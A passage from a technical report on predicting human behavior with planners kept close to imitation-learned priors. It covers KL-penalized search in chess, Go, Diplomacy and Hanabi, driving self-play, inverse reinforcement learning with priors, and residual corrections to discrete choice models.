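D is an upper bound on the player's possible rewards. R_T is the player's regret, the amount by which the best fixed policy in hindsight would have beaten the policies the player used. With a suitable step size, regret grows logarithmically, so R_T/T goes to zero as T grows and the limit approaches D/λ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.1 nats at λ = 10, but at λ = 0.1 it is 10 nats, which rules out very little.

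The other guarantee covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, the average policies approach a Nash equilibrium of the original game to within an error of λβ. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing policy alone. β is ln(1/τ) for the action with the lowest prior probability. If that probability is 0.01, β is 4.6, and at λ = 0.1 a player might still gain as much as 0.46 by deviating. Diplomacy has seven players, so only the limit on distance from the prior applies to it.

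With a uniform prior, piKL-hedge converges to a quantal response equilibrium, a standard model from economics in which each player follows a softmax rule and expects the others to do the same. A human prior adds information about which actions people tend to take for reasons other than the actions' value.

Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single λ with a probability distribution. At each iteration, every player draws a λ and uses it in the update rule. The distribution can be read as a population of different types of player, some who mostly follow convention and some who mostly calculate. In most turns, λ was equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1.

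A mixture of this kind gives large mistakes a higher probability than a single λ that matches it on smaller mistakes. Suppose half of all players have λ = 0.1 and half have λ = 1, and they choose between two actions with equal prior probabilities. The mixture gives the worse action a probability of 0.19 when its value is 0.5 lower and 0.13 when its value is 1 lower. A single λ of 0.35 also gives 0.19 in the first case, but only 0.05 in the second.

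To play well against people, the agent used a λ at the low end of the range, but it planned as if the other players' λ values came from the whole range. A modeler who wanted to predict people would use the whole range.

### Training the prior and choosing λ

These systems get their priors from behavior cloning on human games. For chess, Jacob and colleagues used three existing Maia networks, each trained on about 10 million online games between players of similar rating. For Go, they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. The prior should give every possible action some probability, because the planner can never choose an action whose prior probability is zero. A softmax output does this automatically, but a table of counts needs a small amount added to each cell.

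Modelers usually choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best held-out log-likelihood. This requires three separate datasets for training the prior, choosing λ, and computing the final score. If they choose λ on the prior's training data, the prior fits better than it would on new data, and λ comes out too large.

A little calculus shows what this procedure looks for. With the Q values held fixed, the slope of the average log-likelihood with respect to 1/λ is

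average Q of the actions people took − average Q the model expects

When 1/λ is zero, the model is just the prior. Moving away from the prior therefore improves predictions only if people's choices have a higher average Q than the prior predicts. At the best λ, the model's average Q equals that of people's choices. In the three-action example, suppose people take the first action on half of the held-out occasions, while the prior gives it a probability of 0.2. The best λ is then 1/ln 4, or 0.72. If the prior had given the first action a probability of 0.5, the best λ would be infinite and planning would not improve the predictions.

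Jacob and colleagues report that in chess and Go, imitation policies trained on strong players play worse than the players themselves, probably because the networks do not look ahead. The best value of c depended on the players' rating. Log-likelihood was highest at c = 5 for chess players rated around 1500 and at c = 2 for those rated around 1900. With 49 visits, these values correspond to λ of about 0.71 and 0.29. The researchers attribute this to stronger players planning more deeply and responding to smaller differences in value.

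The data determine only the ratio of reward to λ. Multiplying every reward and λ by ten leaves Q/λ unchanged, and therefore every predicted probability. As Piray and Daw note, changing λ is equivalent to changing the units of reward. In a game the rules fix those units, so λ has a definite meaning, although a λ of 0.1 in Diplomacy is not comparable with a λ of 0.1 in chess. When the reward itself has to be learned, the modeler can set λ to 1 and estimate the reward weights on that scale, or fix one reward, such as −1 per minute of walking, and estimate λ. Without such a convention, nobody can distinguish a person who cares little about rewards from one who is strongly attached to habit.

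### Fitting the reward when the prior is given

When the reward is unknown, the modeler learns it by freezing the prior, setting λ to 1 and writing the reward as a weighted sum of features. With all the weights at zero, the model is identical to the prior. The fitting procedure then adjusts the weights until the model's expected feature counts match the recorded ones, as it does without a prior. The weights therefore describe only how the recorded behavior differs from the prior's predictions.

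Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived this method by finding, among the distributions over routes that match the recorded feature counts, the one closest in KL divergence to a baseline policy's distribution. The solution is the route formula given earlier, with the baseline as the prior. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a KL formulation that covers both this method and the maximum entropy method.

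Boularias and colleagues added a small tolerance by which each feature count can miss its target, which keeps a feature's weight at zero if the model already comes close enough without it. They also added a way to estimate the expected counts from sampled routes, reweighted to reflect the current reward, so the modeler does not need to know how actions change the state. In a simulated 50-by-50 grid, ten expert demonstrations and ten random routes were enough to recover a reward close to the true one.

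Another approach is to estimate the person's policy first and then infer the reward from it. In a single choice, the difference in value between two actions is λ times the difference in ln(π/τ), so in the three-action example one can calculate from the policy (0.40, 0.37, 0.22) and the prior that the first action is worth 1 more than the others. In a sequence of choices, many rewards usually fit the same policy. Dvijotham and Todorov's *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* avoids this ambiguity by using Todorov's setting, where rewards are assigned to states, the passive dynamics are known, and the policy therefore determines the reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses least squares to select one of the rewards that fit.

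In all of these methods, the fitted reward depends on the prior. Suppose the noise on the walker's northern block comes from roadworks. Before they began, she went east on 60 mornings out of 100, out of habit, and now she goes east on 80. A prior trained on the earlier mornings gives east 0.60, and the fit puts the reward of the noisy block at −1.98, so the noise lowers the reward by 0.98. With a uniform prior, the fit also attributes her old habit to the noise and gives −2.39. A prior trained on the current mornings already gives east 0.80, which matches her current choices, so the fitted reward is −1 and the noise appears not to affect her.

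All three models give east a probability of 0.80 today, so held-out choices from the same weeks cannot distinguish between them. Once the roadworks end, the probabilities they give are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.80 respectively.

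## What the penalty gains in predicting people: board games, Diplomacy and driving

Penalized planners are easiest to test in board games, because the rules define the reward. Since players want to win, a modeler can keep that reward fixed and test whether planning near an imitation policy predicts people better than the imitation policy alone. In driving, the reward is unknown, and the experiments described below use one written by hand.

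### Chess and Go

Jacob and colleagues started from the three Maia chess networks and their own Go network. They used each network alone to predict human moves in test games, then ran 50 simulations of tree search with it and took the most visited move as the prediction. They repeated the search with five values of the exploration constant c. The table gives the percentage of human moves predicted correctly, with c converted to the penalty weight λ. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

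| Players predicted | No search | λ ≈ 1.43 | λ ≈ 0.71 | λ ≈ 0.29 | λ ≈ 0.14 | λ ≈ 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

The ratings are on the Elo scale, where beginners are near 500 and the best professionals near 3000. The gain of 0.2 points for players rated 1100 is doubtful, because standard errors are about 0.1 points and it is the best result from five settings. The gain of 1.1 points for players rated 1900 is much larger than chance would explain.

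The log-likelihood loss also fell with the best λ for each group, from 1.476 to 1.465 nats per move for chess players rated 1500, from 1.440 to 1.418 for those rated 1900, and from 1.388 to 1.359 for Go professionals. The gain of 0.022 nats for chess players rated 1900 is about 2% more probability per move, or a factor of about 2.4 over 40 moves.

A penalty that is too weak worsens predictions by more than the best penalty improves them. At λ ≈ 0.07, the loss for players rated 1500 was 0.122 nats higher than with no search, an increase about eleven times the size of the best improvement. For players rated 1900 and for Go, the harm was three to four times the best improvement. A high λ is therefore the safer choice when there is too little data to tune it.

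Search improves predictions more for stronger players and when players have longer to think, which fits the idea that the search represents planning. For players rated 1900, it raised accuracy by 0.8 points in games with three minutes a side, 1.7 points with ten minutes, and 2.2 points with fifteen minutes plus fifteen seconds a move, although the last figure has a standard error of almost 0.6.

The search may instead improve predictions by supplying tactical knowledge that a bigger network could have learned directly from the moves, since the Maia networks play worse than the strong players they imitate. In that case, the gain would shrink as imitation models improved, whether or not people plan the way the search does.

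### Why search had seemed to make predictions worse

When the Maia researchers added tree search to their networks in 2020, accuracy at predicting human moves fell sharply, and they concluded that pure imitation was best. They had used search settings that the developers of a standard chess engine chose for winning games. Jacob and colleagues got the opposite result, which they attribute to using a different range of settings.

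Their experiment also reproduces the loss of accuracy that search can cause. At λ ≈ 0.07, accuracy is lower than with no search by 3.7 points for players rated 1100, 2.3 points for those rated 1500 and 0.8 points for those rated 1900. A weakly penalized search favors good moves that people tend to miss, and weaker players miss more of them. Programs with no human prior do worse still. Jacob and colleagues tested three versions of KataGo, a leading Go program that learned by playing itself. The versions ranged from upper-amateur to superhuman strength and matched between 35% and 43% of the professionals' moves.

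An earlier program for Diplomacy had a related flaw. It used an imitation policy to list plausible actions for each player, then searched among them with no penalty. The search ignored how much more likely people were to choose some actions than others, and it predicted people's actions much less accurately than the imitation policy did.

### Stronger play without better prediction

Jacob and colleagues tested their penalized planner for simultaneous moves, piKL-hedge, on 226 held-out games of Diplomacy in the "no-press" version, where players cannot talk to each other. At λ = 0.1, it predicted the orders given to individual units about as accurately as the imitation policy, and its log-likelihood was about the same too. It played much better, though. In games against six copies of the imitation policy it took 21.1% of the points, where seven equal players would take 14.3% each. (The researchers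 describe this as an improvement by a factor of 1.4.)

At λ = 0.001, the planner's share rose to 52.7%, compared with 46.5% for the same search with no penalty. It was also about 6% more accurate than unpenalized search, though less accurate than imitation. The penalty probably raised the planner's share because a Diplomacy player rarely wins without help from others, so a good plan requires realistic expectations of them. The penalty applies to every player in the planner's calculations, which keeps those expectations close to what people do.

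Hanabi, the fourth game in the study, is fully cooperative. Players see everyone's cards except their own, give each other a limited number of hints, and try to play cards in order for a maximum of 25 points. Three mistakes end the game with a score of zero. The researchers trained an imitation policy on about 236,000 two-player games from a website and tested it on 4,000 others. Their planner estimated which cards it might hold, then calculated the value of each action by playing the game out many times with the imitation policy in both seats. It combined those values with the prior through the exponential rule for a single choice.

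The imitation policy predicted 63.6% of moves. Search without a penalty predicted 25.3%, and search at λ = 2 predicted 62.4%. At λ = 10 and λ = 20 the planner was slightly more accurate than imitation, but by too little to be statistically reliable. (These values of λ are large because the values in Hanabi can range from −25 to 25.)

The imitation policy and the penalized planner have nearly the same accuracy on single moves, but they predict very different scores for whole games. When the imitation policy played with a copy of itself, drawing each action from its predicted probabilities, it averaged 8.8 points. Two penalized planners at λ = 10 averaged 15.2, close to the 15.9 average in the human games used for training. The closeness is partly luck, since λ = 5 gives 18.7.

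This can happen when a model overestimates the probability of rare blunders. Suppose it gives a disastrous action a probability of 2% on each of 30 turns, while people take it 0.2% of the time. The error raises the model's average log loss by only about 0.01 nats per turn, but at least one disaster occurs in 45% of simulated games, compared with 6% of human ones. Planning removes such errors efficiently because disastrous actions have much lower values than the others.

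Adding a planner can therefore improve a model's performance much more than its predictions of human actions. In chess, the search setting that added 1.1 points of accuracy for the 1900 group also won 88% of games against the network without search. The planner may add little for predicting a person's next move, but it can help a lot in simulating whole games or journeys. In those simulations, a modeler should check whether the simulated people get the same results as real people.

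### Search with better imitation models

The Maia networks took only the current position as input, and each covered a narrow band of player ratings. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stronger imitation model called Allie. It uses the same kind of network as a language model, has 355 million parameters, and was trained on 91 million fast "blitz" games. It takes all the previous moves and both players' ratings as input and predicts the next move, how long the player will think, and who will win. On 884,049 test positions, Allie correctly predicted 55.7% of moves, compared with 51.6% for the best-matching Maia network for each game.

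Adding search raised Allie's accuracy only to 55.9%. Zhang and colleagues report a benefit for players rated about 2300 and above, whereas search had helped the older networks predict players rated 1900. This supports the explanation that a better network learns much of what search had added. The evidence is not conclusive, because they took their search settings from AlphaZero without tuning them for prediction, and all their games were fast ones, where Jacob and colleagues had found the smallest gains.

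The effect on playing strength was again much larger. Zhang and colleagues had Allie play 7,483 games online against 2,412 people, aiming to match each opponent's level. Without search, its estimated strength differed from its opponents' by 127 rating points on average. With 50 simulations per move, the difference was 80. When they instead varied the number of simulations in proportion to the predicted thinking time, keeping the average at 50, the difference fell to 49.

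Against opponents rated 2500, roughly grandmaster level, the three versions performed at ratings of 2136, 2318 and 2528. The second and third versions, which both use search, each predicted 55.9% of moves overall, although the third performed 210 points higher against the strongest opponents.

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) starts with Maia-3, a 2026 network built on the Chessformer architecture. The chess engine Stockfish scores Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, and a small trained network uses the scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. Although Matilda is not a penalized planner, it tests whether calculation contains information about human moves that a strong imitation model does not capture.

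To isolate the engine's contribution, Carlson trained two versions on the same games with the same random seeds, one with the engine's scores blanked out. The scores reduced the loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 9.6% for those above 3000. The version without them improved on Maia-3 by only about half a percent, so extra training on elite games does not explain the gain. A fully trained version reduced the loss by 18.5% in blitz games by players rated above 3000 and raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%.

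These results cover only the very top of the rating scale. Matilda has no engine scores below 2500, and between 2500 and 2800 it has them only for the slower "rapid" games. Those games are a small share of the data, so its gain of about half a percent in that range barely tests whether search helps. Maia-3 was trained on few players above about 2600 and becomes unreliable there, so the engine helped most where the imitation model was weakest.

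Cheating could also make engine scores look like good predictors of human moves. Accounts run by programs or flagged for breaking the site's rules made up between 76% and 98% of the raw data for ratings above 3000. Carlson removed these accounts, but any players who consulted an engine undetected would remain in the data. A parallel experiment in Go helps to address this because it includes professional games from 2014 and 2015, before programs could beat top professionals. Using KataGo's search with a network trained to imitate human players, Carlson found that search scores reduced the loss by 1.8% for those games and 2.2% for professional games from 2025, a difference that was not statistically significant. The reduction was about zero for strong amateurs.

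Carlson also reports a 41% reduction on positions where the engine refuted the move Maia-3 rated most likely and the player avoided that move. This figure is less informative than it looks because the selection depends partly on what the player did, so any model that gave the engine more weight would do well on these positions.

Search still improves the predictions of better imitation models, but mainly when predicting experts' moves. For club players, no experiment described here shows a clear gain over a model as good as Allie or Maia-3.

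### Values learned from human games

In the planners of Jacob and Zhang, both the priors and the networks that estimate who will win from each position in the search learned from games between people. The Go network, for example, has one output that predicts the professional's next move and another, trained on the actual results, that predicts the result of the game. Allie's estimate also comes from the results of human games.

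In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues started with a value network trained on human games. To improve it, they used a policy also trained on human games to play positions forward for four to eight phases, then trained a new network to predict the old network's estimate of the position reached. In Hanabi, the values came directly from playing the game to the end with the imitation policy.

Q(a) in these systems thus estimates how well a move turns out when people like those in the data play the rest of the game, whereas an engine estimates how well it turns out against good play. Suppose a chess move sets a trap that wins if the opponent misses it and loses otherwise, and nine in ten opponents miss it. With a win worth 1 and a loss −1, the move is worth 0.8 on average against this mix of opponents and −1 against a perfect opponent. A player who knows the opposition may well play it, and a planner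 with human-trained values can predict that choice.

Learning from human data may make the planner a better model of people, who also judge positions by experience, but it makes the gains harder to interpret. A modeler cannot credit an improvement over the imitation policy to the reward and the rules of the game alone, because the planner has learned from the same population as that policy. Removing the prior would still leave the influence of human data in the planner. Matilda's engine scores avoid this problem because Stockfish does not imitate people, but Matilda's learned adjustment determines how it uses the scores.

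The reward in all these games was also known in advance. The experiments show that a planner with the right reward can improve predictions when a penalty keeps it close to an imitation policy. They do not establish whether the method would recover an unknown reward, or how it would behave with a wrong one. Even in chess, a player may want things other than winning. Someone who plays for attractive attacks, or who resigns early to start another game, has preferences that the reward omits and only the prior can reflect.

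### Driving with a designed reward

A driver wants to reach a destination without crashing, but also cares about comfort, courtesy, the law and much else. The driving studies reward only reaching the destination and avoiding crashes, and rely on a behavioral prior for the rest.

They also plan differently from the game programs. Searching ahead for every car at every moment would be slow, so the researchers train a policy in advance by self-play reinforcement learning. Copies of the policy drive all the cars in a simulator, and training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward. The training objective includes a KL penalty for diverging from an imitation policy.

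In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) gave each car a reward of 1 if it came within two meters of its destination in time and 0 otherwise. The simulator removed any car that crashed or left the road. The scenes came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic recordings made by self-driving cars. The imitation policy learned from 200 scenes, about 30 minutes of driving.

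The researchers tested the policies on 10,000 other scenes. In each test, one car followed the policy while the others repeated their recorded movements.

| Policy | Reached destination | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Self-play without penalty | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with penalty | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |

The penalty roughly halved collisions compared with plain self-play, and cars reached their destinations more often. But the collision rate was no lower than with imitation. The study's summary gives a much lower rate of 3%, which was measured on the 200 training scenes with copies of the same policy driving every car. Cars trained only with each other can learn to pass closer than human drivers would expect.

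Cornelisse and Vinitsky also measured the average distance between a car's simulated and recorded positions. On the training scenes, with the policy controlling every car, this was 0.31 for imitation, 0.54 for self-play with the penalty and 1.32 for self-play without it. The policies exactly matched the human's combination of acceleration and steering, out of 651 possible combinations, 5.6%, 3.3% and 0.2% of the time, respectively. The penalty recovered much of the accuracy that self-play had lost. Even with the penalty, though, adding a planner to imitation made predictions of human drivers less accurate, while improving the driving itself.

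The researchers used the human's final position in the recording as the destination and gave it to all three policies, along with the human's speed and heading there. A forecaster would not normally have this information. It does not bias the comparison among the policies, but it makes all their errors smaller than they would be in a real forecast.

### Stronger priors and more simulation

Cornelisse and Vinitsky's imitation policy was weak, with a 44% success rate. In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) used a much larger one, a network called CAT-K that predicts the movements of all road users together. Its predictions guided a far smaller policy during self-play, and the small policy then drove without it. They scored the small policy's driving with the Waymo Sim Agents benchmark, which compares features of the simulated traffic, such as speeds, distances between vehicles and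 positions on the road, with those of the recorded traffic and combines the results into a realism score, where higher is better.

Plain self-play scored 0.710 for realism, a version of Cornelisse and Vinitsky's method scored 0.716, and the new method scored 0.741. CAT-K, the prior that the new method learned from, scored 0.766 by itself. Chang and colleagues report that the new method's small policy had lower collision and off-road rates than the large imitation networks, and it simulated about nine times as many scenes per second.

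The training objective had an unusual feature. Besides penalizing divergence from the reference model τ with weight β, Chang and colleagues added a reward of α ln τ(a) for each action. Both terms favor actions that the reference model finds likely. For a single choice, the best policy is then

π(a) ∝ τ(a)^(1 + α/β) exp(Q(a)/β)

so the prior counts more than once. If α equals β and two actions have the same task value, a prior of 0.80 and 0.20 becomes 0.94 and 0.06. If drivers really choose 80 to 20, the loss rises from 0.50 to 0.62 nats. The extra term may help training by giving the policy feedback at every step, but someone who wanted calibrated probabilities would leave it out.

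Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, went back to a small imitation policy and used more simulation instead. They trained the cars for 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They varied the amount of human data used to train the prior from 10 minutes to 30 hours, and compared the resulting policies with SMART, a large imitation network trained on the whole Waymo training set, on 10,000 held-out scenes.

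When the surrounding cars repeated recorded movements, the plain self-play cars caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. A prior based on 10 minutes of human driving reduced this to 1.4%, and 30 minutes reduced it to 0.7%. More data brought no clear improvement. SMART caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. The penalized cars' collisions were also milder. Only 2% involved a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% for plain self-play.

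The order changed on realism, where plain self-play scored 0.680, the penalized policy 0.725 and SMART 0.755. Using more than 30 minutes of human data did not raise the penalized policy's score, and Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of the imitation policy limited it. Their scores and those of Chang and colleagues come from different training setups, so they can be safely compared only within each study. In both studies, the penalty made self-play more realistic, but a large imitation model was more realistic still.

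In the 200 hardest scenes, the penalized policies had collision rates of 2.1% to 2.8%. In some of these collisions, a replayed car cut in too abruptly for any driver to avoid it. Replayed cars cannot react, so these rates are only a rough guide to how the policies would fare among people.

### Realism scores and likelihood

None of these driving measures is a held-out log-likelihood. The Waymo benchmark estimates likelihoods of separate features of a simulated scene and then combines them, so a model could match the typical speeds and gaps in traffic while putting the wrong driver in the wrong place. Chang and colleagues' "likelihood reward" is the probability that their reference model assigns to the policy's actions, not the probability that the policy assigns to people's actions.

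The evidence on this point is better for the games. Jacob and colleagues report log-likelihood for chess, Go and Diplomacy, and Carlson reports it for chess and Go. Zhang and colleagues judge Allie's move predictions mainly by accuracy.

The two Cornelisse studies come close to training for likelihood, because their penalty runs from the prior to the policy. It can be written as

KL(τ ‖ π) = −Σ_a τ(a) ln π(a) − H(τ)

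where H(τ), the entropy of the prior, measures how random the prior is and does not depend on π. Reducing the penalty therefore raises the average log probability that the policy gives to actions drawn from the imitation policy. This would be the usual likelihood objective if those actions came from people and the situations from recordings. Here the actions come from a model of people, and the situations are those the simulated cars get into. To measure the real thing, a researcher would need only to give the trained policy the recorded situations and note the probability of each recorded action.

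### What the prior corrects in driving

The 2026 experiment shows a reward error directly. Reinforcement learning normally discounts later rewards, so a car trained on the simple reward hurries to its destination. Cars finished in an average of 38 steps, or 3.8 seconds, without the penalty and 64 steps with it. Cars trained by plain self-play were an average of 13.3 meters ahead of or behind the human's position along the road, but only 2.4 meters to the side. The penalty reduced these errors to 5.6 and 1.3 meters, mostly by correcting the cars' speed.

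Cornelisse and colleagues note that people want to arrive on time, but usually not as early as possible. The designed reward still favors early arrival, even after the prior has slowed the cars down. Where the prior gives little guidance, such as at an unfamiliar kind of junction, the same planner could therefore speed up again. Better realism on Waymo scenes would not reveal this risk.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky raised the general problem in 2024. They wrote that they did not know the true reward and were relying on imitation to supply its missing parts, but were not sure that a KL penalty could do so.

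By contrast, Chang and colleagues found that once the large reference model guided their policy, they could remove the reward for reaching the destination without making the policy perform worse. Drivers may still care where they are going. The reference model had learned from drivers who were already heading for their destinations, so it already reflected that goal and the reward added little, just as a prior trained on the walker's current mornings already contains her dislike of the noise.

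## Adding a learned correction to the planner's scores

In the driving studies, an imitation policy supplied what the designed reward left out. A modeler can also learn the missing part directly, as a number added to the planner's score for each action. Most papers call this number the residual, but this report calls it the correction.

### After planning or inside the reward

A correction f(s, a) can go on the scores once the planner has computed them:

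π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/λ + f(s, a))

For a single choice, a behavioral prior τ is a correction of this kind, with f(a) = ln τ(a). Conversely, exponentiating any f and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives a prior. The two kinds of hybrid can therefore make exactly the same predictions.

Modelers train a prior to predict choices by itself and add the planner afterwards, whereas they train a correction with the planner's scores already in the formula, so it only has to supply what those scores miss. The walker goes east on 80% of mornings, while the planner with a reward of −2 for the noisy block gives east a probability of 0.73. A correction of 0.39 in favor of east closes this gap and is equivalent to a prior of 0.60. An imitation policy trained on the same mornings gives east 0.80. Combining it with the planner at λ = 1 would raise the probability to 0.92, because the walker's dislike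 of the noise would count twice.

The correction can also go inside the reward. The planner then adds g(s, a) to the reward of each move before it works backwards from the destination, so corrections to later moves affect earlier choices. In the earlier problem, east is worth 1, while north leads to a second corner with an alley worth 2 and a main street worth 0. With the softened sum and a temperature of 1, the planner predicts that 88% of people at the second corner will take the alley. If only half do, a correction of −2 on the alley fixes that prediction whether it is added after planning or inside the reward, but the two methods give different predictions at the first corner. Adding the correction after planning leaves the probability of going north at 0.76, because the planner still uses a value of 2 for the alley. Adding it to the reward lowers that probability to 0.42. Correcting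 after planning suits a lapse that people do not foresee, such as missing the entrance to the alley. If they dislike the alley and know it in advance, the correction belongs in the reward.

The recursion with a penalty at every step is a case of the latter, because it gives the same policy as an ordinary softened planner whose reward for each move is r(s, a) + λ ln τ(a | s).

### Weighting a theory against a network

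Researchers who study travel and economic choice have developed many of these models. Most cover one decision at a time, such as whether to take the bus or drive, so a formula with no lookahead replaces the planner. Economists call an option's score its utility. In their standard model, the multinomial logit, utility is a weighted sum of attributes such as time and cost, and the softmax rule turns utilities into choice probabilities.

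Wang, Mo and Zhao (2020), in *Theory-based residual neural networks*, combined a theory's utility with a neural network's:

V(a) = (1 − δ) V_theory(a) + δ V_network(a)

The combined prediction uses only the theory at δ = 0 and only the network at δ = 1. Both receive all the inputs. The researchers fitted the theory first, froze it, and then trained the network to improve the combined predictions.

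The method was tested on three surveys of hypothetical choices. In Singapore, people chose between walking, the bus, ridesharing, driving and a self-driving car, and the theory was a multinomial logit. The other two surveys offered pairs of monetary options. In one, the options differed in risk and the theory was prospect theory. In the other, they differed in delay and the theory was hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to immediate rewards. Each survey contained between 5,340 and 8,418 choices. The table gives accuracy and average log loss (lower is better) on held-out choices for a three-layer network.

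| Model | Travel | Risk | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal guessing | 20%, 1.609 | 50%, 0.693 | 50%, 0.693 |
| Theory alone | 50.6%, 1.254 | 69.2%, 0.602 | 56.7%, 0.684 |
| Hybrid, δ = 0.00001 | 53.1%, 1.207 | 75.6%, 0.502 | 68.9%, 0.523 |
| Hybrid, most accurate δ | 57.0%, 1.237 (δ = 0.008) | 89.2%, 0.343 (δ = 0.9) | 77.6%, 0.437 (δ = 0.05) |
| Network alone | 55.8%, 2.861 | 88.3%, 0.353 | 71.2%, 0.909 |

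The hybrids beat both of their parts on each survey, though Wang and colleagues compared 26 values of δ on the test data, which slightly overstates how well the best ones perform. For travel, accuracy overstates the improvement. The hybrid was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the logit, but its log loss was only 0.017 nats lower. With a five-layer network, every travel hybrid in their results had a higher log loss than the plain logit, because these networks were far too confident when they were wrong. At δ = 0.008, accuracy was 56.4%, but log loss was 3.118, about twice the loss from guessing.

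The correction also changes the model's predictions about policy. If the bus fare rises by 1%, the logit predicts that bus use will fall by 0.58%, the network predicts 1.84%, and the hybrid with δ = 0.008 predicts 0.94%. But that hybrid also predicts that a higher bus fare would make people walk less.

### Keeping the inputs apart

When both parts see the bus fare, its effect is the sum of a weight in the theory and whatever the network has learned about fares. Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2020), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*, avoided this by dividing the inputs:

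V(a) = β · x(a) + f_a(q)

In a learning logit, the theory uses the variables x and the network uses the variables q, with no overlap. A variable in x can then affect the predicted choice only through its weight β, which keeps its usual meaning.

Their main data came from a 1998 Swiss survey about the Swissmetro, a proposed underground magnetic train. Respondents chose between it, an ordinary train and a car. The researchers trained on 7,234 choices and tested on 1,802. The plain logit, with its nine weights, had a log-likelihood of −0.80 nats per test choice. Giving a network the same variables as the theory improved this to −0.70. Keeping the theory unchanged and giving the network only the variables it didn't use, such as income, trip purpose and the cantons of departure and arrival, improved it to −0.66. The best version left only time, cost and frequency in the theory and reached −0.61.

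The separated model also had more information, so the improvement from −0.70 to −0.66 does not show that separating the inputs improves prediction. A fairer comparison is with a plain logit given all the variables, which scored −0.73. The difference of 0.12 nats between it and the best hybrid comes from nonlinear effects and interactions that a weighted sum cannot represent. Some of that difference may be inflated, because each respondent answered questions about several trips. If one person's answers fell into both the training and test sets, the network could have used age, income and canton to identify that person.

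The stronger evidence for separate inputs comes from the weights. Dividing the weight on time by the weight on cost gives the value of an hour of travel time, which is about 116 Swiss francs in the plain logit and about 64 in the best hybrid. (The paper tabulates the inverse ratio under the name "value of time".) Nobody knows the true figure, so Sifringer and colleagues also simulated 100 data sets with known weights. The simulated people's choices depended linearly on three variables, and also on an interaction between two others that the modeler had overlooked. The plain logit's estimate of one of the main weights was off by 27% on average. When the network shared the theory's inputs, that error rose to 60%, and the ratio between two weights was off by 460%. With separate inputs the errors were 7% and 11%, about the same as for a model that included the true interaction.

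That simulation suited the design because the effects missing from the theory involved only the variables given to the network. A learning logit cannot represent a person who minds cost less when her income is high if one of those variables is in the theory and the other is in the network. It also cannot correct the theory if the theory gives the effect of cost the wrong shape.

How much to leave to the network also depends on the amount of data. In a second Swiss survey with only 1,089 training choices, a learning logit with a detailed theory predicted better than the plain logit. A version whose theory included only time, cost and distance overfitted.

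### Corrections that depend on the other options

The multinomial logit assumes that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is available. In the textbook example, half of commuters drive and half take a red bus. The city then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. The logit predicts a third for each option, but the sensible prediction is a half for the car and a quarter for each bus. A correction that produces this prediction has to lower each bus's score by ln 2, and only when both buses are running.

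Wong and Farooq (2019), in *ResLogit*, designed a correction for such cross-effects. Each layer m of the network takes the current scores h of all the options, multiplies them by a matrix θ, and subtracts the result after a smooth transformation:

h_m = h_(m−1) − ln(1 + exp(θ_m h_(m−1))), with h_0 = V_theory

The entries of θ describe how strongly a high score for one option lowers or raises the score of another. The final correction is the sum of what all the layers subtracted, so the theory's original score always remains in the total. Wong and Farooq report that the model predicted travel choices significantly better than an ordinary neural network.

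This network receives only the theory's scores, so if the theory leaves out crowding, the correction has no direct information about it either. In standard economic theory, people pick the option with the highest sum of a fixed utility and a random term, so adding an option can never make another more popular. A ResLogit model is more flexible and can predict that it does. This might describe a real effect, such as an overpriced option making another look like a bargain.

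Apparent cross-effects may also come from missing variables. In the Swissmetro data, a model that treated the car and the ordinary train as similar options predicted better than the plain logit. When Sifringer and colleagues let the network use the remaining variables, the estimated similarity disappeared and modeling it no longer improved predictions.

### Correcting every turn of a route

Ma and Seo (2025), in *Incorporating Graph Neural Networks into Route Choice Models*, extended ResLogit to sequences. Their planner is the recursive logit, the link-by-link model of transport economics, which uses the softened sum. The reward for turning from road k onto road a is v(a | k), a weighted sum of travel time, speed, a right-turn indicator and a constant for each road, with a fixed penalty for U-turns. They added a correction g(a | k) that depends on the rewards of the other turns at the same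 intersection. It goes inside the reward:

V(k) = ln Σ_a exp(v(a | k) + g(a | k) + V(a))

A driver in this model therefore takes the corrections at later intersections into account.

The data were 547,222 vehicle trips on a simplified network of 1,026 road links in Tokyo. Ma and Seo fitted the models on three weekdays, used a fourth to decide when to stop training, and tested on a fifth. The plain planner's log-likelihood was −1.48 nats per trip. The best established variant, which lets the randomness of choices vary between roads, reached −1.28, and the correction raised it to −0.55. The average probability given to the route driven rose from 0.53 to 0.76.

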